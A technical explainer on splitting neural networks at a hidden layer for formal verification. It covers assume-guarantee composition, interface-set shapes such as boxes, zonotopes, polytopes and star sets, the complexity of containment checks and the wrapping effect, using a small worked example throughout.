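# Splitting neural networks into sub-networks with hidden-layer specifications for verification

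## Neural network verification and the rule for cutting a proof in two

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, which can be infinite. Testing checks only one input at a time. Engineers want such proofs for networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, recognise traffic signs or predict power flows in an electricity grid. The proofs require a lot of computation, and the amount can grow steeply with the size of the network. One way to reduce it is to cut the network at a hidden layer and specify a set in which the activations there must lie. The proof then splits into two smaller ones, which show that the first part's outputs always lie in the set and that the second part behaves acceptably on all of it.

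### What a verifier proves

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers x, computes z = Wx + b, where the matrix W and vector b are fixed, and applies a simple function to every entry of z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually omits it. A neuron is on when its entry of z is at least zero and off otherwise. When the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, only linear arithmetic remains, so the whole network is a continuous function made up of linear pieces, possibly very many.

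A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The question is whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For an image classifier, X might hold every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y every output in which the correct label has the highest score. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines each instance in the field's annual contest as a precondition, a postcondition, a network and a time limit. The competition files describe the counterexample, so "unsat" means that no such input exists and the property holds. Here, by contrast, Y always holds the acceptable outputs.

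A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what matters, and it will serve as the running example:

- inputs x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1
- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2 + 2)
- y = (h1 + h2)/2 - 2

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. The sum inside each ReLU is never negative on these inputs, so both ReLUs act as the identity, x2 cancels, and y equals x1. The property therefore holds with a margin of 0.5, but some verification methods fail to prove it.

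A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the tool reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete tool sometimes has to return "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' description of PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List. They describe it as sound, meaning that its output bounds always enclose the true outputs, and as complete on ReLU networks, meaning that it reaches a true-or-false answer if it can run long enough.

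Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations, so a soundness guarantee may not hold in practice. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that whether a point very close to a property's boundary counts as a counterexample may depend on the numerical details of the run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that some methods rely on sophisticated solvers whose heuristics may also break soundness.

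### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer, from the limits on the inputs. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. In the running example, both sums range from 0 to 4, so h1 and h2 each get the interval [0, 4], and y gets [-2, 2]. These bounds are valid but too loose, since the proof needs a bound of 1.5. They are loose because h1 reaches 4 only when x2 = 1 and h2 reaches 4 only when x2 = -1, but separate intervals don't capture this dependence. Better methods bound each neuron by linear functions of earlier ones and substitute back to the inputs. On this network they recover y = x1 exactly, because the sums are never negative and each ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Precision is lost when a neuron is unstable, meaning that its bounds l and u satisfy l < 0 < u, so it may be on or off. *Counterexample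 Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual treatment, which bounds the ReLU from above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and from below by a line αz, with a tunable slope α between 0 and 1. With l = -1 and u = 1, the upper line is at 1/2 when z = 0, where the true value is 0. This error carries into later layers, where further relaxations add to it.

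When the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and considers separately the cases where the neuron is on and where it is off. In each case that ReLU is linear, which removes its slack and lets the verifier compute tighter bounds. It helps to add the property to the network as a final neuron whose output must stay positive. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) explains that a case then needs no further work if its lower bound is positive, and is split again otherwise. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe this as a tree search that stops when a branch yields a concrete input that violates the property, or when the verifier has ruled out every leaf.

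With k unstable neurons, that tree can have 2^k leaves, and the underlying problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in all cases. In practice, the strongest tools do far better than the worst case. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, took first place in the 2025 and 2026 contests. Ladner and colleagues report that it still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties, about 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The properties covered six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, and the timeout rate on the worst network was 14.33%.

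All of this treats the network as a single problem from input to output, a monolithic encoding. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) already used the word "monolithic" for optimisation approaches of this kind. In the encoding it describes, every hidden neuron gets a 0/1 variable that records whether it is on or off, and linear inequalities tie that variable to the neuron's value. The result is one mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) for the entire network. The paper's tool, Sherlock, used gradient search to reduce the number of calls to this program, but still needed it to certify the final bound. Within 20 minutes, Sherlock solved none of 100 random networks that had ten inputs, five hidden layers of 50 neurons and roughly half their weights at zero. Solvers have improved a lot since 2017,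 but the number of yes/no decisions in a monolithic problem still grows with every layer.

### The composition rule

Cut the network at a hidden layer. The prefix P is the sub-network before the cut and maps inputs to activations. The suffix S is the sub-network after the cut and maps those activations to outputs, so f(x) = S(P(x)). Now choose a set I of activation vectors at the cut, the interface set. The rule is this:

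> If P(x) is in I for every x in X, and S(h) is in Y for every h in I, then f(x) is in Y for every x in X.

To prove the rule, let x be any element of X. Then h = P(x) lies in I by the first premise, so S(h) = f(x) lies in Y by the second.

The interface set is thus both the postcondition of the prefix and the precondition of the suffix. The proof does not depend on ReLUs or any other property of networks, so it works for any two functions applied one after the other. This includes functions computed with rounding, provided that both halves of the proof concern the rounded functions and not their idealised versions.

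The two-part rule extends to K parts by repeated application. Let f be f1 followed by f2 and so on up to fK, with I0 = X and IK = Y, and let I1, ..., I(K-1) be interface sets chosen at the cuts between the parts. Suppose each fk maps I(k-1) into Ik. Then, by the two-part rule, f1 followed by f2 maps X into I2. Applying the rule again to that pair and f3, and continuing in the same way, shows after K - 1 applications that the whole network maps X into Y. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, which introduces the tool CoVeNN, states this version as its first theorem. Each of the K obligations is an ordinary verification query on a smaller network, so an existing verifier can handle it without any information about the other parts. Once the interface sets are fixed, the obligations are also independent of one another.

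Every value the suffix uses must cross the cut. In a residual network, some connections skip over layers, so the cut is a set of edges in the computation graph, and the interface set must constrain the values on the skipping edges along with the rest. Properties that compare the output with the input also need the input values to cross the cut. One competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, requires the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller to stay close to a linear function of its input. The competition's file format could not express this, so the benchmark's proposers added a skip connection that carries the input values through to the output, and any cut through that network must include this connection.

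Splitting a proof in two can greatly reduce the worst-case search. If each half of the network has 20 unstable neurons, branch and bound on the whole network may explore 2^40 leaves, about 1.1 trillion, whereas separate searches of the halves explore at most 2^20 each, about two million in total. Compositional methods are attractive because the leaf counts add instead of multiplying. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the prefix may need a separate proof for every inequality that describes I. The suffix must also be verified for all of I, including activations that no allowed input produces, so neurons that were stable in the original problem can become unstable.

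The rule comes from assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s for programs made of interacting processes. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) give its simplest form in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. If one component satisfies a property under an assumption about its surroundings, and the surroundings meet that assumption, then the whole system satisfies the property. In their setting, the network is one component of a vehicle, alongside the brakes and the controller. Such components feed back into each other, and the general theory needs inductive arguments to make reasoning from circular assumptions sound. A feed-forward network avoids this problem because information runs through it in one direction. The verifier must still find suitable assumptions, which Păsăreanu and colleagues call the main challenge.

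### Other ways to divide the work

"Splitting" has several meanings in this literature, and only one of them is a cut by depth.

A verifier can divide the input region X into pieces and prove the property for the full network on each piece. In the running example, splitting x2 at zero lets interval arithmetic prove the property. With x2 between 0 and 1, h1 lies in [1, 4] and h2 in [0, 3], so y is at most (4 + 3)/2 - 2 = 1.5. The other half is symmetric, so the property holds. Splitting x1 at zero instead does not help, because both hidden neurons can still reach 4 on the upper half and the bound stays at 2. A verifier can also split ReLU cases, as in branch and bound, but the running example has none to split because neither neuron is unstable. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT branches on inputs for smaller networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks, while CORA, from the Technical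 University of Munich, does both at once.

Both kinds of splitting divide the cases, but each subproblem still runs through every layer. They are also lossless, meaning that the property holds on X exactly when it holds on every piece. Cutting by depth gives subproblems with fewer layers, but the suffix proof can use only the set I, not the inputs, and if I is badly chosen, the proof fails even though the property is true. The two ideas can be combined, since the verifier that handles the prefix or the suffix can also branch.

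*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in yet another sense. It examines when a trained classifier can be split into smaller modules, each responsible for particular classes, that together preserve its decisions near the boundaries between classes.

### Which interface sets work

Two sets at the cut decide everything. The exact image E is the set of activations that the allowed inputs really produce, that is, all P(x) with x in X. The safe preimage B is the set of all activations from which the suffix gives an acceptable output, that is, all h with S(h) in Y. The first premise of the composition rule is then just the statement that I contains E, and the second is the statement that I lies inside B. So an interface set works exactly when

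E ⊆ I ⊆ B.

If the property is true, every activation in E leads to an acceptable output, so E lies inside B, and both E and B work as interface sets. If the property is false, some allowed input produces an activation outside B, so no interface set can contain E while staying inside B. A true property therefore remains provable in principle wherever the network is cut.

In the running example, the prefix acts on the input square as a linear map and carries its four corners to (4, 2), (2, 4), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The exact image is the diamond with these corners, and its area is 8, twice that of the input square. The suffix gives y ≤ 1.5 exactly when h1 + h2 ≤ 7, so the safe preimage is everything on or below the line h1 + h2 = 7. On the diamond, h1 + h2 is at most 6, a value it reaches along the edge from (4, 2) to (2, 4), where x1 = 1. This leaves a strip between the diamond and the line,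 and any set that contains the diamond and stays within h1 + h2 ≤ 7 proves the property.

One such set needs only one inequality, h1 + h2 ≤ 6.5. The suffix proof follows directly because y is at most 6.5/2 - 2 = 1.25. The prefix proof must show that (x1 + x2 + 2) + (x1 - x2 + 2) is at most 6.5, which holds because the sum simplifies to 2·x1 + 4 and never exceeds 6. A verifier that propagates linear bounds cancels x2 and proves this immediately, but one restricted to intervals adds the upper bounds 4 and 4, gets 8 and fails, even though the interface set is valid. An interface set is therefore usable only if the available verifier can check it on both sides of the cut.

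The obvious candidates, E and B, are mostly impractical to compute. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that if the input set is a union of polyhedra (regions bounded by flat faces), then so is its exact image at every layer of a ReLU network. E can therefore be computed exactly by propagating the pieces forward one layer at a time. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) gives an algorithm for the reverse direction, which starts from an output set and works back through each activation function and linear map. The obstacle is the number of pieces. In a small example from *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, a single target polytope at the output becomes four polytopes further back and sixteen by the input layer.

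Knowing E or B would not settle much either. If I = B, the prefix proof has to show that every allowed input reaches a safe activation, which is the original question. If I = E, the suffix proof is the original question, and E has to be described first. Verification queries don't normally require such a description. *PREMAP* (2024), a framework for approximating preimages, contrasts robustness queries, which have yes-or-no answers, with preimage computation, which must return an explicit description of a whole set.

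A compositional proof needs an over-approximation of E, a set that contains the exact image and usually more. The set must have a description short enough to compute with, and it must stay inside B. In the running example, the strip between E and B is wide and its edges are straight. In a real network, E and B can both be unions of very many polytopes in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a simple shape may not fit between them.

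## Shapes for the interface set: boxes, zonotopes, polytopes and unions

A verifier requires a finite description of the interface set, so in practice the set takes one of a few standard shapes. These differ in how well an affine layer and a ReLU preserve them, how many numbers it takes to describe them for n neurons, and how hard it is to check that the prefix's outputs stay inside the set.

The running example has no unstable neurons, so it can't show how well each shape handles them. Lowering both hidden biases from 2 to 1 and adjusting the output to match gives h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2 + 1) and y = (h1 + h2)/2 - 1. Both ReLU inputs now range from -1 to 3, so both neurons are unstable. The largest possible y is still 1, at x1 = 1, so the property y ≤ 1.5 still holds with a margin of 0.5.

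### Boxes

A box gives each of n neurons its own interval, l_i ≤ h_i ≤ u_i, so it takes 2n numbers to store. It can also be described by its centre c and a vector r of half-widths. After an affine layer Wh + b, the smallest box containing the image has centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The image itself is usually slanted and fills only part of that box. A ReLU maps a box exactly onto another box, whose intervals are found by applying the ReLU to both ends of each original interval.

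To show that the prefix stays inside a box, a verifier has to prove 2n bounds, an upper and a lower one for each of the n neurons. If it already has another shape at the cut, it can compute that shape's bounding box and compare it with the target box. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) reports that such a check usually takes about 2n comparisons.

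In the running example, the exact image is a diamond that touches all four sides of [0, 4] × [0, 4], so no smaller box contains it. That box also contains (4, 4), where y = 2, so no box at this cut can prove the property, however precisely the verifier treats the suffix. The shifted example fails in the same way because its smallest enclosing box, [0, 3] × [0, 3], contains (3, 3), where y = 2.

### Boxes with difference and sum constraints

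The natural way to tighten a box is to add inequalities on pairs of neurons, such as h_i - h_j ≤ d or h_i + h_j ≤ s. For n neurons, bounding every difference and every sum from above and below takes 2n(n - 1) inequalities, or 2n² with the box included, which is 20,000 for 100 neurons. A shorter list is often enough. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) sometimes bounds only the differences between adjacent neurons.

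An affine layer does not preserve this form. The difference between two neurons in the next layer is a weighted combination of all the neurons in the current one, so the verifier has to compute a fresh bound for every pair, typically by solving a linear program. Passing through a ReLU is easier. ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) always lies between 0 and a - b, so an interval for the difference remains valid once it has been widened to include zero. For sums there is the identity

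ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) = max(0, a, b, a + b),

so the new upper bound is the largest of zero, the two separate upper bounds and the upper bound on a + b.

Which constraints help depends on the suffix. In the running example, h2 - h1 equals -2·x2 and lies between -2 and 2. Adding those bounds to the box removes the corners (0, 4) and (4, 0) and cuts the area from 16 to 12, but (4, 4) remains because its difference is zero, so y can still reach 2. The single inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 6, which holds on the whole diamond, gives y ≤ 1 even without the box, although the half-plane it describes has infinite area. Whether an interface set works therefore depends on how tight it is in the directions that affect the suffix's output, and its volume is a poor guide.

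Together, the bounds 2 ≤ h1 + h2 ≤ 6 and -2 ≤ h2 - h1 ≤ 2 describe the diamond exactly. The sum constraint also gives the true maximum of y in the shifted example. There the two pre-activations sum to at most 4 and each is at most 3, so the identity gives h1 + h2 ≤ 4 and therefore y ≤ 1.

### Zonotopes and the ReLU step

A zonotope is the set of all points c + Ge, where c is a centre, G is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and every entry of the vector e ranges over [-1, 1]. The columns of G are called generators. Unlike a box, a zonotope can represent two neurons' dependence on the same input, because the same entry of e can affect both neurons.

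An affine layer maps a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G exactly to another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. In the running example, the coefficients are x1 and x2. The centre is (2, 2), x1 contributes the generator (1, 1) and x2 contributes (1, -1), so the zonotope is the diamond itself. At the output, the generators become 1 and 0 because x2 cancels, and y lies in [-1, 1].

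ReLUs are where a zonotope loses precision. Let z be the pre-activation of neuron i. Its bounds follow directly from row i of the description:

l = c_i - Σ|G_ij| and u = c_i + Σ|G_ij|.

If l ≥ 0, the row stays as it is. If u ≤ 0, the row becomes zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and no linear expression equals ReLU(z), so the verifier uses λz for some slope λ between 0 and 1 and adds a term to cover the error.

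The error is ReLU(z) - λz. It equals -λz when z is negative and (1 - λ)z when z is positive. So it is zero at z = 0, rises to -λl at the left end of the interval and rises to (1 - λ)u at the right end. The range that the extra term must cover is as short as possible when those two end values agree, which happens at

λ = u/(u - l).

With this slope the error lies between 0 and 2μ, where μ = -ul/(2(u - l)). A new coefficient e_new, again between -1 and 1, covers that range:

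h_i = λz + μ + μ·e_new.

The verifier multiplies c_i and row i of G by λ, adds μ to c_i, and appends the new generator to G as a column with μ in row i and zeros elsewhere. The new generator has its own coefficient because the error depends on z in a way that the old coefficients cannot express linearly.

The true ReLU now lies in a band between two parallel lines of slope λ. The upper line is the one that bound propagation uses. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepPoly, a widely used bound-propagation method, pairs this line with a flat lower bound of zero. A zonotope cannot combine lines of different slopes this way, because one generator adds a band of the same height at every z.

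In the shifted example l = -1 and u = 3 for both neurons, so λ = 3/4 and μ = 3/8. The pre-activations are 1 + e1 + e2 and 1 + e1 - e2, and the step turns them into

- h1 = 1.125 + 0.75·e1 + 0.75·e2 + 0.375·e3
- h2 = 1.125 + 0.75·e1 - 0.75·e2 + 0.375·e4

When the suffix adds them, e2 cancels and the sum is at most 2.25 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 4.5. This gives y ≤ 1.25, which proves the property that the box could not, though the sum constraint gives a tighter bound of 1. No zonotope can match the exact image, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and the image is a pentagon, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 2), which is not.

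The description also allows h1 to fall to -0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Choosing λ = 0 would avoid this, but h1 would then become 1.5 + 1.5·e_new, an interval with no link to the inputs. The result would be the box again.

Because the slope depends on l and u, a smaller input set does not always give a smaller zonotope. With l = -1 and u = 1, the slope is 1/2 and the lower line is at -0.05 when z = -0.1. Shrinking the interval to [-0.1, 1] raises the slope to 10/11 and moves the lower line to about -0.09 at the same z, so the new zonotope contains a point that the old one excluded. Fischer and colleagues encountered this with DeepZ, a verifier that propagates zonotopes. They use binary search to look for the largest region that DeepZ can prove safe, but treat the result as a best effort because DeepZ may verify a larger region after failing on a smaller one.

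A zonotope also needs more storage than a box. It takes n(m + 1) numbers, and each unstable neuron adds a generator. Suppose a network has 784 input pixels, all free to vary, and is cut after three layers of 200 neurons. In the worst case, where all 600 neurons are unstable, the zonotope has 784 + 600 = 1,384 generators and takes 277,000 numbers, against 400 for a box. Verifiers can reduce the number of generators by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one. The crudest choice is its bounding box, whose half-width in row i is Σ|G_ij|. In the running example, this would turn the exact diamond back into [0, 4] × [0, 4].

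### Testing whether one zonotope contains another

If the verifier propagates a zonotope through the prefix and uses the result as the interface set, the prefix proof is already complete. If the interface set is instead a zonotope from another source, such as an earlier proof, the verifier must show that the computed zonotope lies inside the given one.

A linear program can test whether a single point p lies in the zonotope. It finds coefficients e with Ge = p - c whose largest absolute value is as small as possible, and p lies in the zonotope exactly when that value is at most 1. For a whole inner zonotope, every point must pass this test. Checking the corners is enough, because the worst point is a corner, but a zonotope with m generators can have up to 2^m corners. Checking against the outer zonotope's faces can also be impractical, because m generators in n dimensions can produce 2·C(m,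 n-1) faces, where C counts the ways to choose n - 1 generators from m. Twenty generators in ten dimensions can produce 335,920 faces.

Kulmburg and Althoff proved in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that no method avoids this growth in general unless P = NP. A single point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one disproves containment, and the point test checks it quickly, but no comparably short certificate is known for proving containment. The problem is hard even when the inner set is a cube, which they showed by relating the largest cube inside a zonotope to a distance problem already known to be NP-hard. Certifying that a box lies inside a zonotope is therefore no easier than the general case.

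The problem does become polynomial for any fixed number of dimensions, and one might hope that cutting at a narrow layer would exploit this. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that the hope is limited. Under a standard conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the dimension, so enumerating corners is essentially the best possible method. Their argument also explains why the difficulty is so familiar. Build a zonotope from segments that run from the origin to the vectors a_i. In a direction v, it reaches as far as Σ ReLU(a_i·v), which is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If another zonotope has vectors b_j, the first fits inside it exactly when

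Σ ReLU(a_i·v) - Σ ReLU(b_j·v) ≤ 0 for every v.

A zonotope containment test is a neural network verification query, so a split proof that ends in one replaces part of the original problem with another verification problem.

In practice, verifiers can use a sufficient test from Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. Let the inner zonotope have centre c and generators G, and the outer one centre d and generators H. The test looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

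G = HΓ and d - c = Hβ,

and such that in every row the absolute values of Γ and β add up to at most 1. To see why this is enough, substitute: c + Ge = d + H(Γe - β). The row condition keeps each entry of Γe - β between -1 and 1, so every inner point is also an outer point. The search for Γ and β is one linear program. A failed search settles nothing, because the test requires the outer coefficients to be a single linear function of the inner ones, while true containment lets them vary freely from point to point. Kulmburg and Althoff's paper describes the condition the wrong way round, as necessary but not sufficient.

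In the running example, the diamond and the box both have centre (2, 2), so β = 0. The box's generators are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and each generator of the diamond is half of one plus or minus half of the other. The absolute values in each row of Γ add up to 1, so the test confirms that the diamond fits inside the box. When testing whether the box fits inside the diamond, they add up to 2, and the test correctly fails.

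Sadraddini and Tedrake tried the containment test on more than 10,000 random zonotopes in 3 to 10 dimensions and measured how much further than necessary they had to shrink the inner zonotope before the test succeeded. This loss was below 1% for nearly 98% of them and never exceeded 10%. They found a three-dimensional pair for which containment holds but the test fails unless the inner zonotope is shrunk by 0.85%. Hidden layers have far more than ten dimensions, and they expected that the loss might be significant there.

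Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, proved a worst-case bound for the test when the two zonotopes have the same centre. If the inner zonotope fits and has m generators, the test is certain to succeed once that zonotope is shrunk by a factor of √m. With 400 generators this factor is 20, far worse than anything in the experiments. They also proved that the test is exact when the outer zonotope has n linearly independent generators, as a box or a slanted box does. The linear program can be a burden to solve, since Γ has about 1.9 million entries when both zonotopes have 1,384 generators.

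Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, replace √m with a factor of order √(d/log d), where d is the dimension. This is better for zonotopes that have accumulated many generators. Their algorithm samples points of the inner set and has a small probability of wrongly reporting containment. It is therefore well suited to finding a point that lies outside the outer set, but it can't prove containment with certainty.

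Fischer and colleagues avoid the problem. They propagate zonotopes through the prefix but store only bounding boxes as interface sets, so every check only compares intervals. If the suffix proof fails, they shrink the box until the proof succeeds. Shrinking makes sense for a set that other proofs may reuse, but it doesn't help with a single proof. In the running example, the box has to shrink to [0.5, 3.5] × [0.5, 3.5] before y ≤ 1.5 holds on it, and that box no longer contains the corners of the diamond.

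### Polytopes and star sets

A polytope is the bounded solution set of r linear inequalities, Ah ≤ b, and storing them takes r(n + 1) numbers. The sets in the previous sections are either polytopes already or become polytopes when intersected with a box. A polytope can also be described by listing its corners, but a box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners and only 40 inequalities, so verifiers usually use inequalities.

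This form makes the prefix proof straightforward, because appending the matrix A to the prefix as one more linear layer turns each inequality into an upper bound on one output neuron. The proof therefore needs r bounds. If the verifier holds a zonotope at the cut, it can check a row a exactly, since the largest value of a·h is a·c plus the sum of |a·g| over the generators g. For the row (1, 1) on the running example's diamond, this is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. It is therefore easy to check that a zonotope satisfies a set of inequalities, although checking that it lies inside another zonotope is hard. Eisenbrand and colleagues note that containment can always be checked in polynomial time when the outer set is described by inequalities.

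Inequalities are awkward to propagate through an affine layer. If the layer's weight matrix W is invertible, the verifier can rewrite them in terms of the new variables. Otherwise it has to eliminate variables, and Sadraddini and Tedrake warn that this can produce exponentially many inequalities. Star sets avoid the elimination. A star set consists of all points c + Vα where α satisfies a list of inequalities, so it is like a zonotope except that its coefficients range over a polytope instead of a cube. An affine layer changes c and V but leaves the inequalities on α as they were.

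The exact method for a ReLU splits the star at z = 0 for every unstable neuron, so k unstable neurons can give 2^k stars. The approximate method keeps a single star and introduces a new variable t for each unstable neuron's output, with t ≥ 0, t ≥ z and t ≤ λ(z - l). These inequalities form a triangle, the tightest convex region around a single neuron's ReLU. In the shifted example, the triangle removes the impossible negative activations, but its upper side is the zonotope's upper line, so the bound on y stays at 1.25.

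Checking whether one star set contains another is also intractable in general. Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear test extends to star sets and is exact when the columns of the outer star's V are linearly independent, which is impossible when V has more columns than there are neurons.

DeepPoly's bounds also form a polytope, but they bound each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons, so the polytope constrains the activations of several layers at once. To use these bounds at a cut, the verifier has to keep the earlier variables or substitute them away, and Singh and colleagues report that this substitution takes the most computation in the analysis. Fischer and colleagues considered such sets for their stored interfaces but rejected them because every containment check would require a linear-programming solver.

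### Unions of convex sets

All the shapes so far are convex, but the exact image of a ReLU prefix may not be convex. A union of K convex pieces can approximate that image more closely than a single convex shape. Affine layers and ReLUs act on each piece separately, so the union takes K times as much memory and computation, and more if exact ReLU steps split the pieces further. The suffix proof also becomes K independent proofs, one for each piece.

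The prefix proof is harder, because the verifier must show that each input reaches at least one piece, and different inputs may reach different pieces. Sadraddini and Tedrake give an exact encoding of the requirement that a polytope fit inside at least one of several others, using a 0/1 variable for each candidate. This requirement is stricter than fitting inside their union. For example, the interval [0, 2] lies in the union of [0, 1] and [1, 2] but in neither interval alone. A verifier can still prove containment in the union by dividing the input region until each part maps into a single piece.

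In the running example, splitting x2 at zero gives two boxes, [1, 4] × [0, 3] and [0, 3] × [1, 4], whose union proves the property. The union has an area of 14, while the box with difference constraints failed despite its smaller area of 12. The convex hull of the two boxes would also prove the property, because the suffix here is linear and so reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner of one of the boxes. Keeping the boxes separate helps only if the suffix is nonlinear.

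Exact ReLU steps also produce unions, which can simplify to fewer pieces than there are on/off combinations. The shifted example has four combinations, but its two pre-activations sum to 2·x1 + 2, which is never negative, so they can't both be below zero. Of the three remaining cases, the one with both neurons on covers the whole pentagon, and the other two map to segments on its edges.

### Giving a hidden-layer constraint to a verifier

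The user can turn either half of a split proof into an ordinary query by exporting that half as a separate network. Whether a tool can handle the suffix query directly depends on which input regions it accepts. A tool that accepts only boxes can still handle the other shapes if the user rewrites the query.

A zonotope needs one extra linear layer. The new inputs are the coefficients e, each in [-1, 1], and the new layer computes h = c + Ge before the suffix begins. This layer merges with the suffix's first affine layer, and the query is exactly equivalent. In the running example, the merged network computes y = e1, so even interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 1. However, the network now has m inputs instead of n, which can hurt a verifier that branches on inputs.

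Inequalities can move from the precondition into the property. To prove that y ≤ 1.5 wherever h1 + h2 ≤ 6, the verifier can prove over the whole box that either h1 + h2 > 6 or y ≤ 1.5. The network then needs a skip connection, like the one in the LinearizeNN benchmark, to carry h1 + h2 to the output, and the tool has to accept properties that contain "or". This rewriting is also exact, but it gives bound propagation less information about the inputs. On [0, 4] × [0, 4] neither alternative holds everywhere, so the verifier has to branch. Splitting the box into 64 squares with sides of 0.5 is enough to decide whether the property holds.

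A mixed-integer program can include the same constraint directly as one more row, and Cheng and colleagues used such a program for their suffix. For a star set, the user combines both rewritings by adding a linear layer that computes c + Vα and putting the inequalities on α in the property. A union needs a separate run for each piece.

The table compares the shapes for n neurons at the cut. The bounds on y come from the best set of each shape, except for zonotopes and star sets, where they come from the ReLU steps described above.

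| Shape | Bound on y, running / shifted example | Numbers stored | Proving that the prefix stays inside | Suffix query for a box-only tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 / 2 | 2n | 2n bounds | Direct |
| Box with all differences | 2 / 2 | n² + n | n² + n bounds | Inequalities move into the property |
| Box with all differences and sums | 1 / 1 | 2n² | 2n² bounds | Inequalities move into the property |
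| Zonotope, m generators | 1 / 1.25 | n(m + 1) | Nothing further if propagation produced it; otherwise co-NP-complete in general | Extra linear layer |
| Polytope, r inequalities | 1 / 1 | r(n + 1) | r bounds | Inequalities move into the property |
| Star set, m variables and r inequalities | 1 / 1.25 | (n + r)(m + 1) | Nothing further if propagation produced it; otherwise intractable in general | Extra linear layer, and inequalities move into the property |
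| Union of two boxes | 1.5 / 1.5 | 4n | Split the inputs, then 2n bounds for each part | One run per box |

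## How over-approximation grows from one cut to the next

When a proof has several cuts, each interface set is also the input set for the next sub-network. The next interface set must therefore contain the images of all activations in the current one, including those that no real input produces. A small excess at the first cut can become a large one by the last. How fast it grows depends on the weights, the shape of the sets and the positions of the cuts, and exact formulas exist for simple cases.

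### The wrapping effect

The problem is older than neural network verification. *Interval analysis theory and applications* (2000) recounts that the first book on interval analysis, published by Ramon Moore in 1966, dealt mainly with initial value problems. The task is to follow a differential equation forward in time from a starting point known only to lie in a box. If the motion is a rotation, one time step turns the box, but the program can store only upright boxes, so it wraps the turned box in a larger upright one. The next step turns the larger box, including corners that the motion never reaches, and the program wraps it again. Moore named this the wrapping effect.

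When an upright square is turned through an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is cos θ + sin θ times as wide. Eight turns of 45 degrees bring the original square back to where it started, but if each turn is applied to the previous box and the result is boxed again, the final box is (√2)^8 = 16 times as wide. Splitting the same full rotation into sixteen turns of 22.5 degrees, with a new box after each, gives a factor of 72, and the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink further.

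Lohner's *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect* (2001) treats the wrapping effect as a general problem in computing error bounds. One standard remedy is affine arithmetic, which tracks shared coefficients as a zonotope does. Rump and Kashiwagi's *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* describes it as a well-known tool for reducing the effect.

In a neural network, the weight matrices take the place of the rotation. Each affine layer turns a box's half-widths r into |W|r. If every ReLU is on and the verifier stores a box after each of k layers, the final half-widths are

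|W_k| · ... · |W_2| · |W_1| · r.

But k affine layers in a row amount to one affine map, so the tightest final box has half-widths

|W_k · ... · W_2 · W_1| · r.

The two formulas differ only in when they take absolute values. Each entry of the matrix product is a sum over all routes from one input to one output neuron, where each route contributes the product of its weights. The formula for the tightest box adds these products with their signs, so they can cancel, and then takes the absolute value of the sum. The layer-by-layer computation takes the absolute value of each product before adding. The results agree when the products for each pair of input and output neurons all have the same sign, for instance in a network without negative weights. Otherwise, the layer-by-layer box is too wide.

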